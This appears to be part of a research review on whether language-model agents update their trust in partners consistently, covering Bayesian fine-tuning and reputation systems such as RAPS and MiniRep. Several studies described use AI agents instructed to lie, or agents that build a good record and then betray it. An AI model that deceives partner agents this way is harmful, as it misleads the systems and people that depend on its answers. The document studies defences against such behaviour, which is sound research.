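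The predictions also show that a model can be right about its partner and still plan to earn little. In one example, the model noted that its partner consistently returned $5, but planned to send $0, $3, $3, $0, $0 and $0. These transfers would earn $4. Sending $2 in all six rounds would earn $18, because each time the partner would receive $6 and return $5. The model was playing a conscientious character, so it may have been portraying someone cautious rather than trying to earn as much as possible. *The Personality Illusion* reports a related mismatch, finding that the personality traits models claim to have don't reliably predict what they do.

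In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about a specific opponent. They had three small models, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, play five games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker. At each decision, they asked the model for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding and computed which actions would be best if those beliefs were true. The models chose one of those actions 39 to 53% of the time, compared with 36 to 38% by chance. The researchers asked for the belief and the action in separate prompts that described the opponent differently, so a model may have acted on a belief it didn't state. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied show a similar gap, since they could usually have earned more by acting on their decoded beliefs.

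Written reasoning lets a model connect its belief to its choice, but the model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or fail to act on its conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separates these two failures in poker, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The agents failed mainly by drawing conclusions that didn't follow from their reasoning.

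*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning helps a model act on its beliefs. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a maze with a key and a locked door. The researchers decoded its belief about its position from its activations, then estimated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given that belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded belief became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a better sense of position. But the researchers also had to infer the model's preferences from its moves. With four moves to choose from, the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterward. Part of the loss before reasoning may therefore reflect a poor estimate of those preferences.

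## Can agents be made to update more consistently?

Developers can try to fix an agent that updates badly by training the model to update better, or by having an ordinary program keep each partner's record and give the model the result. Researchers have tried both, mostly with partners who behave the same way throughout.

### Imitating a Bayesian program

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to copy a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveler and is then told which one the traveler wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a traveler can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. A traveler's preferences never change, and the 624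 travelers cover nearly every combination.

The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. If a traveler picks a 4-hour nonstop flight for $750 over a 10-hour flight with two stops for $100, the program lowers the probability that the traveler cares only about price. The researchers wrote out ten conversations per traveler containing the program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and adjusted the models' weights to reproduce those recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flight the traveler actually wanted.

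The table shows how often each model picked the right flight from new sets of three, after one round and after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

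The Bayesian Assistant went from 58% to 81%. People who did the task for 48 of the travelers went from 39% to 47%, so they learned more than the small untrained models but much less than the trained ones. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds instead of five, made no meaningful difference.

Training on the program's guesses works better than training on the correct answers because, early in a conversation, the correct answer depends on preferences that can't yet be inferred from the text. A model trained on correct answers is therefore partly learning noise. The program's guess depends only on information the model also has. With enough conversations, the noise should average out and both kinds of training should lead to similar predictions, but the researchers had only 6,240.

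Models trained only on flights also got better at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in a web shop, where the exact Bayesian solution is hard to write down. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) also report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that the trained models gave more weight to choices that revealed more about a traveler's preferences, whereas the agents in the poker studies failed to weigh evidence by how informative it was.

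Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the trained Gemma models. The model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. When the model trained on guesses was wrong, it usually leaned toward the Assistant's second choice.

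The researchers also decoded each model's beliefs about the traveler and fed them into the program. The model trained on guesses chose about as well as its own beliefs allowed. The other model didn't use all the information in its beliefs. Transplanting the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's choices, but not to the level of the first. So better beliefs led to better choices here, and the training also improved how the model turned beliefs into choices.

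It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to trust, because a traveler has tastes but doesn't fail or cheat. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest to testing an unreliable partner when they replaced some of the traveler's choices with random ones. Replacing one choice had no significant effect on agreement with the program, but replacing three lowered it.

### Learning which partner to believe

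Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied partner reliability directly. Their agent answers a multiple-choice question after seeing four partners' answers, and it has a record of those partners' answers to five earlier questions. In the harder version, one partner is always right and the other three argue for wrong answers.

In preliminary tests with two partners, models trained only to get the final answer right mostly ignored their partners' records. The researchers tested this by making the reliable partner wrong and the unreliable one right on the current question, so the accuracy of a model that relied on the records should have dropped sharply. On math problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, which could read its partners' reasoning, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%.

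The proposed remedy has two steps. The model first reads only the record and summarizes how reliable each partner is. It then answers the current question using that summary instead of the record. In one variant, the model must also name the most trustworthy partner, and training rewards it for naming the right one. Only the two small Qwen models received this training, while the larger models just followed the two steps.

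The table shows this variant's results on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, in the version with misleading partners. In the last column, the partner with the perfect record gives a wrong answer.

| Model | Named the reliable partner | Accuracy alone | With partners' answers, no record | With record | With record, trusted partner wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
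| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The record helped every model, but some of the improvement came from the two-step procedure rather than the training. Qwen 3-4B scored 84.4% with the same procedure before training, slightly higher than afterward. But training raised Qwen 3-8B's score from 70.0% to 83.3%.

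On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger models still named the reliable partner 85 to 92.5% of the time. The small models did so only 40 to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The record doesn't show which answers were correct, so the model has to work that out for itself, and the small models probably failed at this rather than at counting. With an answer key, one question would be enough to tell a partner who is always right from three who are always wrong.

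Recognizing the reliable partner mattered for accuracy. When Qwen 3-8B saw only its partners' answers on GPQA, it was right 75% of the time if it had named the reliable partner and 33% if it hadn't. The difficulty of the current question is unlikely to explain that gap, because the model names the partner before seeing the question. But its overall accuracy was 50%, no better than the 52.5% it scored alone.

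The last column shows that using the record made every model less accurate than if it had ignored its partners. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35%, although it scored 90% alone. Whether it was wrong to follow a partner with five correct answers out of five depends on what it expected of partners. A counting learner with a uniform prior would expect that partner to be right with probability 6/7. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the two make independent errors, then when they disagree, the agent's answer is 1.5 times as likely to be correct as the partner's. By that standard, Gemini deferred far too much. But an agent that expected partners to be either always right or always wrong, as they were in this experiment, would have had good reason to defer.

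Zhou and colleagues found that giving the model its own independent solution alongside the partners' answers made it more robust when all the partners were wrong. They list sudden changes in reliability as an open problem.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting

A reward for correct answers can teach an agent to guess, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding decisions that fit the evidence. In one of its tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to answer. Because the rules are known, the simulator can compute the exact posterior at every step. If two cups remain, lifting one of them gets a reward close to zero, while naming one gets about −7, even if the cylinder is under it.

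The researchers trained three models that can read images and tested each on three sets of puzzles, two of which were not used in training. Every model improved on every set, by 17.1% on average. After training, the agents acted on their written beliefs more often, but those beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and the agents' searches were no more informative. Before training, when agents lacked enough evidence and had just written that several answers were possible, they still answered 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and puzzle. After training, they did so 0.1 to 2.2% of the time.

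This is relevant to agents that estimate a partner well and then decide badly, but these puzzles had no partners, and what the agent uncovered was never misleading. A developer could build a similar reward from games with scripted partners, since the simulator could compute the probability of each partner's moves. The agent would then learn how much evidence it needs about those particular scripts, which might be a poor guide to how much it needs about other partners.

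### Letting a program keep the count

The alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. RAPS, a system by Li and colleagues, gives every agent a "watchdog" that judges each message from a partner. The program keeps two totals per partner, x for bad messages and y for good ones. Both start at 1 and shrink by a tenth before each new judgment is added, so this version of the beta update shrinks the prior along with the evidence. The expected chance of misbehavior is x/(x + y), and the agent sends work only to partners for whom this is below 0.7. The table shows a partner that behaves well eight times and then misbehaves every time.

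| Record so far | x | y | Expected chance of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 good | 0.43 | 6.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 good, 1 bad | 1.39 | 5.51 | 0.20 |
| 8 good, 5 bad | 4.35 | 3.62 | 0.55 |
| 8 good, 9 bad | 6.29 | 2.37 | 0.73 |

A program like this removes several of the faults found in models. It treats the hundredth observation the same way as the tenth, and only a new judgment changes the estimate, so it can't drift or harden while the agent is thinking. Order still matters because older evidence counts for less, but the designer chose the rule that discounts it and can inspect that rule.

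Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, with some agents instructed to lie. With two truthful agents and three liars, accuracy was 83.0% with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. With no liars, it was 88.2% and 86.9%, respectively. The gain with liars is large, but it isn't clear that the counts produced it. The published algorithm resets the counts for every question and allows at most five rounds, so no partner builds up much of a record. Removing the reputation system also removes the watchdog, so much of the benefit may come from checking each message.

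Ye and Steinhardt use reliability scores to decide which accusations to check. In their simulated markets, a small language model investigates once the scores of everyone who has reported an agent add up to at least two thirds. A new reporter starts at two thirds, so its first report triggers a check. If that report is false, plain counting lowers the reporter's score to 0.5, and it needs two valid reports to get back to two thirds. In the version with heavier, escalating penalties, the score drops to 0.33 and the reporter needs six. In 10 of 12 settings, that version separated good agents from bad ones better than checking every report did, usually with less checking.

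An accurate score doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, however. In RAPS and these markets, a program applies the score. When the model has to apply it, the benefit is less certain: scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, and exact probabilities had mixed effects in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*

### What the program can't decide

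The arithmetic is only as good as the judgments that go into it. Suppose a watchdog approves 90% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. A partner with reliability θ then gets approval with probability

0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ.

The expected approval rate is 0.83 for a partner that is right 90% of the time and 0.55 for one that is right half the time. A program that counts approvals as successes will settle on these figures with increasing confidence. A designer who knew the watchdog's error rates could correct for them, but those rates may differ from task to task. In RAPS, the watchdogs also run on the same model as the agents they judge, so they may well miss errors that those agents make in good faith.

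Someone also has to choose the prior, which sets how the system first treats new agents. RAPS starts every agent at a 0.5 probability of misbehavior, below the 0.7 cutoff for exclusion, so it still assigns work to a new liar. One bad message raises the probability to only 0.68, so RAPS doesn't exclude the agent until it sends a second in a row. Li and colleagues acknowledge this early period of vulnerability. A stricter prior would shorten it, but would also exclude honest newcomers after a single misjudged message.

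### Partners who build trust and then betray it

The partner in the RAPS table sent eight good messages and then nine bad ones before the program excluded it. Without forgetting, exclusion would have taken 20 bad messages. After a hundred good messages, it would take 12 bad ones with forgetting and 235 without. Forgetting therefore helps a great deal with a partner that starts sending only bad messages. It does little about one that alternates between good and bad messages, because that partner's score stays around 0.5 and never reaches the cutoff.

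RAPS can also use reports from other agents. To guard against slander, it treats a report that differs too much from the agent's current belief as evidence against the witness, and ignores the report unless the agent already trusts that witness. This may cause the agent to distrust and ignore the first honest witness to a betrayal, whose report will differ that much from what the agent believes.

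Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *MiniRep* against partners that earn a good reputation and then attack. Ten agents, up to three of them malicious, answer the same question, and the system combines their answers. MiniRep weights each agent by its record but lowers the weight if the current answer looks suspicious. It checks how well the answer agrees with the others, how a small language model rates its correctness, and whether it shows signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model.

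On competition math, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time without attackers and 61.95% with them. The best of seven alternatives, which included Jøsang and Ismail's beta system, reached 59.25% and 54.37%. MiniRep led by about 7.5 points with or without attackers, so most of its lead seems to come from picking better answers in general rather than from resisting deception. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and on programming problems without attackers, MiniRep did slightly worse than majority voting.

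Only some of the attackers in those averages built trust first. For these attackers, the researchers give detailed results on the programming problems, in eight settings. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five settings, tied in two and lost in one. Its wins were by 1 to 3 percentage points, or one to three of the 100 problems in each setting. The alternatives solved 78 to 82% of the problems, partly because three traitors in a group of ten can't easily outvote the rest. A harder test would give the agent a single partner, as in the trust game, so that no majority could protect it when that partner betrayed it.
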